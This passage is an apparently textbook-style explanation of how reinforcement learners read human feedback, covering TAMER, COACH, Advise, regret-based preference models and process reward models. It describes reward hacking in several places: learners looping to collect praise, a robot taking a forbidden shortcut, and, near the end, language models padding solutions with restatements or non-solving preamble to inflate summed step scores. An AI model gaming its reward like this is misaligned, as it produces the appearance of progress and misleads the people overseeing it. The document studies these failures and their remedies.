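The guarantee concerns the best policy, not how quickly the learner finds it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several common learning algorithms, the bonuses have the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial action values. A potential therefore works like a first guess, which the learner corrects with experience. If the initial values are too low, the time the learner needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task.

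Forcing human reward into this form has two drawbacks. The more basic one is that the trainer can no longer define the task. The bonuses give every policy the same total from a given state, so without a programmed reward the learner has no reason to prefer one behaviour to another.

The conversion also discards much of the trainer's feedback about actions, because a potential assigns values to states and her key presses mostly rate actions. Knox and Stone tried to work around this in 2010 by setting the potential of each state to the highest reward their model predicted for any action there. In the corridor, the trainer's best reward is +1 at both A and B, so both cells have the same potential. At γ = 0.9, the bonus is −0.1 whether the learner steps from A to B or back again, so it no longer reflects her preference for going forward.

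In the mountain-car task, this conversion influenced learning less than any of the seven other ways they tried of using human reward. They took this as a sign that human reward carries information about which action is better in a given state but little about which states are better. They noted that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which would not have used information about states.

Other researchers developed dynamic potential-based advice, which turns advice about actions into a potential that develops during training. It was meant to accept any advice without changing the best policy, but Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed in theory and in experiments that it fails. They proposed a replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, that succeeds in those cases. Bahrpeyma notes that researchers have extended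 the original guarantee to potentials that change over time, but that the theory offers limited guidance on how changing bonuses interact with neural networks and other parts of modern systems. Designers can't rely on the 1999 proof alone, because a model of a trainer changes with her feedback.

### Combining human and programmed reward

If the designer can write a reward for the task, the learner can use that reward to look far ahead and use the trainer's signals only to decide what to try. Knox and Stone called this combination TAMER+RL. It suits tasks in which success is easy to define but takes a long time to discover. It doesn't help in cases like Nexi's, where the buttons were the only source of reward.

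Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared the four most successful methods from 2010. Each starts with a model R̂ that TAMER has already learned from a trainer. The weight β sets how much influence the model has:

| Method | How the learner uses R̂ |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βR̂ to every programmed reward |
| Q augmentation | Adds βR̂ to its action values, both when choosing and when learning |
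| Action biasing | Adds βR̂ to its action values only when choosing |
| Control sharing | Takes TAMER's preferred action with probability β, otherwise chooses for itself |

In all but Q augmentation, β shrinks after each episode, so that eventually only the programmed reward matters.

In the corridor, whether the learner loops can depend on where it adds the human reward. Suppose the programmed reward is 1 at the goal, γ is 0.9, and the trainer gives +1 for forward steps and −0.5 for the step back. With reward shaping, entering the goal from B is worth 1 + β and looping forever is worth 2.11β, so looping is worth more when β is above about 0.9. With action biasing, the learner adds the trainer's ratings to values it learns from the programmed reward alone. At B it compares 1 + β for going forward with 0.81 − 0.5β for stepping back, so it goes forward whatever the weight β.

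The experiments used mountain car, with models from two earlier trainers, and a second task in which the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Action biasing and control sharing did best, each outperforming TAMER alone and Sarsa(λ) alone on both tasks, in total programmed reward and in performance at the end of training. Q augmentation came next. Reward shaping helped with the car but made no significant difference with the pole, even at the best weight tested. Action biasing and control sharing were also the most robust when Knox and Stone varied the weight β, which is useful because a designer won't usually know the best weight in advance.

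They concluded that human reward helps most when it directly affects which action the learner chooses but not how it learns values. This supports their earlier objection to adding the two rewards. But the evidence comes from only two small tasks, and one of the researchers trained the model used in the pole task.

In 2010, Knox and Stone found that most of their methods worked better when the learner's initial values were low. If these values are too high, the learner follows the trainer's advice, tries her preferred actions first, and lowers its estimates for them. The actions she dislikes keep their inflated values, so they end up looking better.

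In these comparisons, the trainer had finished before the learner began to use the programmed reward. Knox and Stone also designed a version that lets her step in at any time. It gives her model more weight in situations like those she has recently taught:

β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Each f measures how strongly a feature of the situation is present, such as being near a certain position at a certain speed. The matching e, between 0 and 1, rises when she trains the learner in situations with that feature and fades when she stops. β is close to its maximum, c, when she has just trained the learner on all the features present, and close to zero in situations unlike any she has taught.

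With one of the researchers as trainer, both action biasing and control sharing did better than Sarsa(λ) alone, but each condition had only three runs, too few for a statistical test. Training from the beginning worked best. Learning from the programmed reward first was still worthwhile in three of four comparisons and made little difference in the other, so a trainer who arrives late doesn't need to make the learner start over.

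Arakawa and colleagues' DQN-TAMER later extended one of the 2010 methods to larger learning programs by combining it with neural networks. A survey, *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), similarly found that methods that act on the learner's policy generally perform better than those that change its rewards or values. According to the survey, adding feedback to action values can also prevent learning from settling down, because the feedback concerns only the last or next action, while an action value must account for everything that follows.

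Letting the trainer's influence fade protects the learner from her mistakes, but the learner also stops following any of her wishes that the programmed reward leaves out. If she teaches a robot to keep off a carpet and the programmed reward counts only the time it takes to cross the room, the robot will eventually learn to take the shortcut across the carpet. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a penalty for crossing the carpet to the programmed reward or keep the trainer's influence from fading.

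## Reading the signal as a comparison with current behaviour

Most methods so far assume that a trainer judges by a fixed standard, so a given step earns the same signal early and late in training. Music teachers rarely judge this way. A teacher may praise a beginner for getting through a piece without stopping but frown at the same performance a year later, because she compares it with how the pupil usually plays. If people who train machines do the same, a program that pools old and new signals will mix judgements made by different standards.

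MacGlashan and colleagues call feedback of this kind *policy-dependent*. Several earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as the learner improves. This is consistent with policy-dependent feedback, but a tired trainer would also give less. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for clearer evidence by checking whether people praise or punish the same step depending on what the learner did before.

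### One step, three histories

Online participants were asked to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing any green tiles. The instructions said that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and participants saw an example of each. The bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, the alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, starting with a step to the left, and the good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

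The dog walked to the goal three times, following a script, and participants rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. On the third walk it always took the alright route. Only the first two walks differed between groups:

| First two walks | Mean signal for the first step of the third walk | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step to the left if the dog had been walking through the green and to punish it otherwise. The group that had seen the dog walk through the green differed significantly from each of the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. Fatigue can't explain this, since everyone had rated two walks by then.

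MacGlashan and colleagues go further and propose that the advantage is a good model of human feedback, but their own data fit this less well. A dog that takes the alright route on all three walks is doing what it always does, so its first step has an advantage of zero, yet people clearly punished it. If the proposal were right, the dog that had got worse should have received the harshest signal, but it did not. The garden-path experiments also fit the proposal less well, because people still clearly praised correct steps after seven perfect days, when every correct step had an advantage of zero. People seem to compare a step both with the learner's habits and with what they want the learner to do in the end.

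### How an advantage carries the future

Write V for the return that the learner can expect from a state if it follows its current policy π. This is the average of the action values in that state, weighted by how often π takes each action. The advantage is then

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Both terms on the right cover everything that happens until the task ends, so a signal equal to A is about one moment but accounts for all the later consequences.

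Suppose each step in the corridor now gives a reward of −1, γ = 1, and the episode ends at the goal. For a learner that always goes forward, V is −1 at B and −2 at A. Stepping back from B gives a reward of −1 and leads to A, where V is −2, so its action value is −3 and its advantage is −3 − (−1) = −2. Each forward step has an advantage of 0, because the learner already takes that step.

With a less reliable learner, the forward step from B earns some praise:

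| How often the learner goes forward at B | Advantage of going forward | Advantage of going back |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2 | −2 |
| 90% | +0.22 | −2 |
| 100% | 0 | −2 |

Praise fades as the learner picks up the habit, and the trainer can then stop without the learner losing it. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the advantage can also change sign. The middling of three actions has a positive advantage while the learner nearly always takes the worst one, but a negative advantage once the learner has adopted the best. A trainer can therefore praise a halfway improvement and later punish it without contradicting herself.

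The loop from B to A and back has a total advantage of −2 in every row of the table, since the only step available from A is forward and it always scores 0. The values of the cells cancel round the loop, as the potentials did in the last section, leaving only the negative reward for the two wasted steps, so even a learner that adds up these signals gains nothing by going in circles.

This protection disappears if the trainer adds enough praise to every signal. If she adds a constant c, the loop totals 2c − 2, which is positive once c exceeds 1. At c = 1.5, for example, a summing learner gains 1 on every round and never enters the goal. A trainer who sent pure advantages would give no feedback on routine good steps, but most people in the earlier experiments praised them.

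### Putting the trainer in the critic's place

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, keeps the actor and lets the trainer do the critic's job. Leaving out the lag and the eligibility trace described earlier, its update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

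Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is a small step size and f is the trainer's signal. Changing θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner updating its common actions more often than its rare ones.

In an ordinary actor-critic program, f would be an estimate of the advantage. By a standard theorem, updates of this form raise the policy's expected return until no small change can improve it further. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the theorem holds wherever the estimate comes from. If a person's signals equal the advantage on average, they can replace the program's estimate.

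The theorem also allows f to include any amount that depends only on the state. Constant praise at B pushes the learner towards whichever action it takes, forward or back, and on average these pushes cancel. So the generous trainer who traps a summing learner doesn't mislead this simple form of COACH, though her praise makes individual updates noisier.

A trainer would have to know the learner's policy to send true advantages. MacGlashan and colleagues accept that in practice she can only estimate the policy from the behaviour she sees. This is harder when the behaviour is erratic or when she has just arrived.

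They compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning in a simulated grid of 40 cells, in which the learner had to reach a goal worth 5 and avoid cells that cost 1. A simulated trainer used one of three kinds of feedback, with 99 runs for each combination:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learned well | Could fail | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
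| Fixed verdict on each action | Went in circles | Did best | Did nearly as well |
| Advantage | Floundered, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

As expected, each program did best with the feedback it was designed for. The table is more useful for showing how badly the programs did with other kinds of feedback, and COACH's failures were the mildest. The figure for TAMER may not apply to the full method, however. As the paper describes it, the simulated version added a fifth of each signal to its estimate for the action, whereas TAMER normally moves its prediction towards the signal. Early praise for a mediocre action would therefore have stayed in the total until enough blame cancelled it.

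### From a wheeled robot to Minecraft

The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH. Three were simple responses to a pink ball: following it, hiding from it, and keeping a set distance from it. The fourth was to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and the fifth, taught with a lure, was to approach the cylinder. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simple behaviours. It tended to forget earlier lessons, so after learning about the cylinder it drifted off course on its way to the ball.

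MacGlashan and colleagues showed why with a small case. They used many quick rewards to teach a robot running TAMER to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted. Suppose TAMER predicted 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A signal of +1 lowers the prediction for staying, and if it falls below 3, the robot moves. With COACH, any positive signal strengthens the action it refers to. If a trainer presses the key less vigorously as the robot improves, TAMER will therefore lower its prediction for the correct action, while COACH will still strengthen that action. The researcher who trained the robot let praise fade deliberately, so the robot results show what COACH can do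 with suitable feedback but provide little evidence about whether other people would give it.

The neural-network version, Deep COACH, learned from the images on a Minecraft screen. Its two tasks were to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room and to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Arumugam and colleagues first trained part of the network to compress 10,000 images of the room. They report that Deep COACH then learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals.

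Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block reliably, although it needed many more signals before its behaviour visibly changed. In the patrol task it kept stopping, and in some runs it lost what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH had shorter lapses and usually recovered from them. The original COACH, which used a simpler model, did not learn either task properly. It sometimes favoured one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change it. This is a weakness of an update that strengthens whatever the trainer praises.

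The trainers' feedback faded as Deep COACH improved and had almost stopped by the end of the patrol runs. In the walking task most of it was negative, unlike the feedback of the people who taught the kitchen robot. But the fading is weak evidence about how people in general give feedback, because the two researchers who did the training knew how the program was designed to learn, and there were only five runs of one task and three of the other.

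### What the convergence theorems cover

A designer may not know which kind of feedback a trainer will give. Shah and colleagues asked whether one algorithm could learn from three kinds: the immediate reward of each step, a 1 or 0 for agreement with the trainer's intended policy, and the advantage. They concluded that the original COACH could learn a poor policy from the first two, because it does not account for the discount factor.

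Their example offers a choice between 10 points at once and 4 points at once with 10 more a step later. The second option is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only when γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as though γ were 1, so it will choose the second option whatever the actual value of γ.

Their replacement, episodic COACH or E-COACH, counts the steps t since the episode began and updates as follows:

e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

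θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

The trace e doesn't fade within an episode, so each signal applies to every action taken so far. Each action therefore receives credit for all the signals that come after it.

- Under **reward feedback**, this credit adds up to the action's discounted return. On average, E-COACH then makes the same updates as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for maximising return.
- Under **policy feedback**, E-COACH maximises the discounted number of correct actions. The proof relies on the trainer's policy having the highest total. As the corridor showed earlier, this can fail when reaching the goal ends the episode.
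- Under **advantage feedback**, the later signals average zero, because an advantage measures departures from the policy's own average. Only the signal for the action itself makes a difference on average.

These guarantees assume an idealised trainer who is perfectly consistent. Even then, the guarantees cover only reaching a policy that small changes can't improve, or possibly a flat spot in performance that is not a peak, so better policies may exist.

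The third result can fail when trainers praise too generously. If the trainer adds a positive c to every advantage, the later signals average c instead of zero, and an action that prolongs the episode is credited with more of them. In the corridor with γ close to 1, E-COACH would start to favour longer walks once c was above about 1, the same threshold at which a summing learner began to gain from the loop. COACH without a trace avoids this problem but can't learn from delayed reward. If the trace fades within a second or two, like the one for ordinary +1 and −1 signals on the TurtleBot, only praise that comes soon after an action can cause the problem. With the slow trace for the +4 button, later praise can cause it too.

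The factor γᵗ also has a practical drawback. At γ = 0.99 and 30 actions a second, a signal given one minute into an episode would count for roughly a hundred-millionth as much as one given at the start. E-COACH therefore works better with short episodes, or with a γ very close to 1, than in a long session with a robot.

In ten simulated runs of each combination, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER failed with reward feedback and had difficulty with advantages. In principle it should be able to use advantages, since the action with the highest advantage also has the highest action value under the current policy. But the advantages change whenever the policy does, so its model has to keep adjusting. Q-learning faces a similar problem. It appeared to cope in this grid after doing poorly in the earlier one, and Shah and colleagues left open whether it converges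 in general.

### Right or wrong

A simpler reading ignores the size of each signal and treats it as a label marking the action right or wrong. The action-signalling learner in the garden-path experiments worked similarly. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced Advise, a method that combines such labels with a programmed reward.

Advise assumes that each label is correct with probability C. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels that an action has received in a given state. The probability that the action is a good one is

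C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label makes the probability that the action is right 80%, and two make it 94%. With equal numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels, it stays at 50%. When only one action in a state can be right, labels for the other actions count as well, and the weight of action a becomes C^Δₐ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions).

Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the learner's own experience of the programmed reward, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose experience makes the learner 60% sure that going back from B is right, but the trainer has twice labelled going forward as right. The products are 0.4 × 0.94 for forward and 0.6 × 0.06 for back, so the learner goes forward about 91% of the time. As it gains experience, its own probabilities become more extreme and can outweigh a few mistaken labels.

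Since Advise never adds labels up over future steps, the learner can't gain by repeating a loop of actions to collect praise. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) argue in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that labels also make the trainer's job easier, because she only has to judge each action. If the learner added up her signals, she would have to punish an action that causes a problem by more than all the praise she later gives for limiting the damage.

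Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher. They scored each method so that 0 meant no improvement on learning from the game alone and 1 meant the highest possible total. With a correct label for every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Action biasing, one of the two best methods in the last section's comparison, scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise scored higher than action biasing in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

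The designer has to estimate C. If the estimate is close to 0.5, the teacher's labels have almost no effect on Advise. If it is too high, a few wrong labels can lead to a bad policy. Advise also treats mistakes as independent, but a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it every time. More labels would then raise the probability that Advise assigns to the wrong answer.

Cederborg and colleagues tried the method with 26 people, who labelled moves in recorded Pac-Man games. They set C at 0.7 and measured the learner's average score over 1,000 games:

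| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The people did better than the simulated teacher, which knew one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, even one that would also have won. People apparently accepted several good strategies. They gave no label about 30% of the time, and their feedback was less useful when they were told that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval (447 and 371). The wording of the instructions can therefore remove most of the benefit of having a human teacher.

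### Four readings and their symptoms

Researchers still disagree about which reading some of these methods use. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, described TAMER as learning a reward function and Advise as learning from labels. In a longer survey, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, put TAMER among the methods that treat feedback as a value and Advise among those that treat it as a reward. TAMER does the same calculation under either name, but the name affects what a designer asks the trainer to do. The table follows the calculations:

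| Reading | What it assumes of the trainer | Matching algorithm | Symptom when the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | She rates only what the step itself achieves and leaves the consequences to the learner | Q-learning or another program that maximises return | The learner circles for praise and avoids finishing, while its total reward rises |
| Action value | She rates the long-term worth of each action by a fixed standard | TAMER, with γ = 0 | If she rewards only outcomes, the learner masters the last step and nothing before it. If her praise fades, it abandons actions it had learned |
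| Advantage | She compares each action with what the learner usually does | COACH | If she keeps praising anything acceptable, the learner can get stuck in a mediocre habit. With a long trace, it may also dawdle |
| Label | She marks actions right or wrong by a fixed standard, with a roughly known error rate | Advise | If she praises halfway improvements, the old "right" labels outvote her later corrections |

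### Finding out which reading fits a trainer

A designer can fit each reading to recorded behaviour and see which predicts it best. Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2023), in *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making*, did this with the roles reversed. People learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs, while a program rated each move as good or bad. The researchers compared models of how people used this feedback, penalising models with more adjustable parameters.

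In all six groups of puzzles, the best-fitting model treated the feedback as information about an action's long-term worth. A model that treated it as immediate reward fitted about as well as one that ignored it. This is evidence about how people interpret the feedback they receive, and they may give feedback differently. The learners' choices also don't show whether they read the feedback as action value or advantage, because subtracting V(s) from the value of every action in a state leaves the actions' order unchanged.

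To separate those two, the designer needs the trainer's own signals. In the corridor with a cost of 1 per step and a learner that always goes forward when left alone, the four readings predict different ones:

| Step | Reward | Action value | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | −2 | 0 | Right |
| B to A | −1 | −3 | −2 | Wrong |
| B to goal | −1 | −1 | 0 | Right |

Real trainers won't send these numbers, but the pattern suggests some short tests with recordings. If a trainer immediately punishes a mistake that does no visible harm until later, she is not rating immediate reward. If she rates the best move in a bad position well below the best move in a good one, she is giving something like action values, since both moves have zero advantage and would be labelled "right". Letting her respond with a slider can also show whether she punishes serious mistakes more than slight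 ones, whereas a trainer who only labels moves right or wrong would punish both equally.

The test for advantage, as in the dog experiment, is whether feedback on the same step differs after clumsy and after skilled behaviour. It is best to show both versions to the same trainer, which MacGlashan and colleagues did not do. Their averages show that history affects a group's feedback, but not which trainers compare the learner with its past and which keep to a fixed standard.

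## Feedback on short clips and single reasoning steps

Pressing keys while a machine works takes constant attention, so many systems ask people to compare recordings instead. A person watches two short clips of the learner and picks the better one, and the program infers a reward function from many such choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Comparisons largely avoid errors of timing, because each choice refers to specific recorded behaviour. But a choice can still be misinterpreted, since the person may mean that the clip brought more reward while it lasted or that the learner behaved more sensibly in it.

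### Two ways to compare clips

Most systems assume that people prefer the clip with the larger *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip. Since people don't choose with perfect consistency, the program works with probabilities. If the rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, then

P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Equal sums give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The rewards are unknown, so the program adjusts its estimates of them until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

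Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by *regret* instead, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available course. When every action has a predictable result,

regret = V*(start) − (R + V*(end))

Here R is the sum of rewards in the clip, and V* is the return from a state if the learner acts as well as possible from then on. The formula therefore accounts for the state in which the clip ends. A clip with only the best actions has zero regret. The program predicts a choice with the earlier choice formula, using regret₂ − regret₁ in place of R₁ − R₂.

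The two models can rank the same clips in opposite orders. Suppose each step in the corridor gives a reward of −1, γ = 1, and a coin at A adds 0.5 whenever the learner steps back there. A round trip from B to A and back still has a total reward of −1.5, so the learner does best by walking straight to the goal. The best possible return is −2 from A and −1 from B.

| Clip | Sum of rewards | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
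|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to A to B | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| A to B to goal | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

People will prefer the pointless round trip 62% of the time if they judge by partial return, but the walk to the goal 82% of the time if they judge by regret.

Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the larger partial return because it ends before the car hits the wall.

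The regret of a clip is the sum of its actions' advantages with the sign reversed. COACH also uses advantages, but it compares each action with what the learner usually does, while regret compares it with the best the learner could do. When outcomes depend partly on chance, summing the advantages also leaves out luck, so a person who judges by regret won't prefer a clip in which the learner buys a bad lottery ticket and happens to win.

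### Which model fits people better

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to drive a simulated delivery van around a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and some cells had coins or roadblocks that changed this by a dollar. Participants learned the rules by driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

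Each model's score measures how badly it predicted people's choices, so lower is better, and treating every pair as a coin toss scores 0.69. The partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. The clips' start and end states also affected people's choices among pairs with the same difference in partial return, which the partial-return model can't explain.

The regret model was still far from accurate. A score of 0.57 is roughly what a model would get by giving the choices people made a 57% probability. Some of the error is unsurprising, because people can't judge regret exactly if they don't know the best route. The researchers had designed the task so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out.

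The better model also produced better driving when it had few comparisons to learn from. With enough data, both models led to near-optimal routes. The test gave partial return an advantage, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of choices specifically to help it. Without that batch, partial return did worse than a van moving at random.

### What the program cannot learn from comparisons

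A program that assumes partial return can't determine from clips of equal length whether the reward for an ordinary step is −1 or +1. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises both sums equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. In the corridor, however, a learner will walk to the goal if the reward per step is −1 and avoid it forever if the reward is +1. The level of the rewards, which determines whether looping increases the total reward, is therefore partly arbitrary.

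Gambles cause another difficulty. Suppose the learner can take a safe action worth 0 or accept an even chance of losing 10 or winning W. People who judge only outcomes, and never make mistakes, will rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss whether W is 9 or 11, although the gamble is worth taking only if W is more than 10. Knox and colleagues proved that regret avoids both problems. With unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret, the learner can find a reward function whose best policies are the right ones.

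In 2023, Knox and colleagues studied cases where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return. The program then learns an advantage for each action and treats it as a reward. This would do no harm if the estimates were exact, so the problems in their simulated grid tasks, described earlier, came from estimation errors.

For tasks that end, a partial remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the task, with extra steps in which nothing happens and the reward is zero. These steps give the learner a fixed point from which to measure the other rewards. In 30 simulated tasks, this moved the highest estimated score in each state closer to its correct value of zero, but the learner could still be biased towards or against finishing.

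A simpler solution, used by TAMER, is to take the action with the highest learned score and ignore future scores. Knox and colleagues pointed out that developers who train chatbots on comparisons of whole replies already do this in effect, by setting γ to 0. That choice is hard to justify if the comparisons reflect reward, but it makes sense if they reflect advantage.

### Learning the policy directly

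If comparisons contain information about advantages, the program may not need a reward function at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, considered a learner that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. For such a learner, the advantage of an action depends only on how often the best policy π* takes it:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

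The program can score a clip by adding up α log π(a | s) for its actions, discounting later ones. Here π is the program's current policy and α sets the size of the bonus. The program then changes the policy so that the clips people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected. This is supervised learning, with no separate stage in which the program searches for reward.

Suppose the learner goes forward from B 90% of the time, with α = γ = 1. It has only one action at A, so its step there has probability 1 and scores 0. The round trip scores log 0.1, or about −2.3, and the walk to the goal scores log 0.9, or about −0.1. The program predicts that people will prefer the walk to the goal 90% of the time. If they choose it more often than that, training makes the learner go forward from B more often.

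The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the program can't raise all the scores there by the same amount, which removes the arbitrary constant. With a finite set of actions, the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so no loop can have a positive total score.

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, including opening a drawer and picking objects out of a bin. Each clip lasted 64 time steps. When the method received the positions of the arm and objects, it did better on five of the six tasks than methods that first learned a reward function. With images and few comparisons per clip, the results were about equal. Training from images took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, with 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

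In these tests, another program chose between the clips by estimating their regret, so the results show how well the method works when people choose by regret, as it assumes. Results were mixed with 100 or 500 real human choices about simulated walking and hopping robots. On one set of hopping recordings, the method scored 109, while two other methods scored 89 and 87. On one set of walking recordings, it scored 48, against their 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspected that the choices about walking did not follow regret, because one person had made them all using rules planned in advance. The method also requires the designer to know how heavily people discount the future, which would be hard to find out in practice.

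### Getting people to fit the model

Instead of looking for a model that fits people, a designer can try to get people to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried several ways of doing this with the delivery task. They compared each group's choices with those of people who had received no special treatment:

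| Change | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the partial return or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching them, then switching to a new task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small | Too small to be significant |

Showing people the regret or partial return only tests what is possible, because the designer would already need to know the reward function. Teaching people about these measures is practical but tiring. When they then had to learn a new task, people taught to calculate regret reported more difficulty focusing than people taught partial return. Regret training also had less room to change people's choices, because even in the new task, untrained people's choices fitted regret better than the partial-return group's choices fitted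 partial return after training.

Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Both rewordings led to better learned reward functions, even though they changed people's choices only slightly. In a version of the task with tunnels that led to random places, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the expected outcome, but it moved their choices significantly towards regret.

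The significance tests probably make the results look more certain than they are, because they compared individual choices when each group had only nine or ten people, who each made dozens of choices. Training people to choose as a model assumes doesn't correct the model's faults. People trained to use partial return did so, but the program learned worse reward functions from their choices than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what a program can recover from choices based on partial return.

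People can also compare moments within a single recording by marking when the learner got closer to its goal or further from it. They don't have to watch a second clip, but they may favour short-term actions that are easy to judge. Someone watching a robot clear a table will notice when it drops a cup, but may not notice when it puts the plates where the glasses need to go. A program that treated the absence of a mark as approval would learn to hold cups firmly and keep stacking the plates in the wrong place.

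### Grading mathematical reasoning

Language models often solve mathematical problems in written steps, and people can grade each step as well as the final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label steps as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a valid step that was a poor suggestion). The researchers used labels only up to the first mistake. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a *process reward model*, which predicts the grade for each step.

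They used this model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the language model that wrote them. They scored each solution by the probability that all its steps were correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for the individual steps. In 2023, this method solved 78.2% of a set of test problems, considerably more than choosing with a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

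A correct step doesn't necessarily help to solve the problem. In early labelling sessions, solutions could get stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made little progress. The grading instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) include a separate "OK" label for steps that are correct but redundant, such as restating earlier information or adding "Good job!" But a step in the wrong direction can still count as "good" if the approach was logical, so these grades are closer to "right" and "wrong" labels than to measures of how much a step achieved.

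### Why extra steps can pay

Adding up such grades gives a language model a reason to write more steps. Suppose a solution has three useful steps, each with a score of 0.9. The model then adds three restatements of the question, which score 0.95 because they are hard to get wrong:

| Way of combining scores | Three useful steps | With three restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 5.55 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.63 |
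| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The sum more than doubles, although the solution is no better. The restatements add reward without progress, as the steps back and forth in the corridor do. Multiplying the scores discourages padding, and taking the minimum neither rewards nor penalizes it.

In the training runs described earlier, language models learned to write preliminary thinking without solving the problem. Cheng and colleagues traced this failure to how the step scores were combined. People who use process reward models to choose among finished solutions often judge each solution by its lowest step score, but reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. In one training example, three introductory steps scored well and some later steps contained errors. With summation, the update made the introduction more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely.

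Their repair makes the return from a step equal to the lowest score from that step onwards. Once the worst step has passed, the return is zero. To implement this without rewriting the training program, they multiply each score r by a weight:

e^(−r/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

When T is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the worst step, so the weighted sum of the scores is approximately the lowest score.

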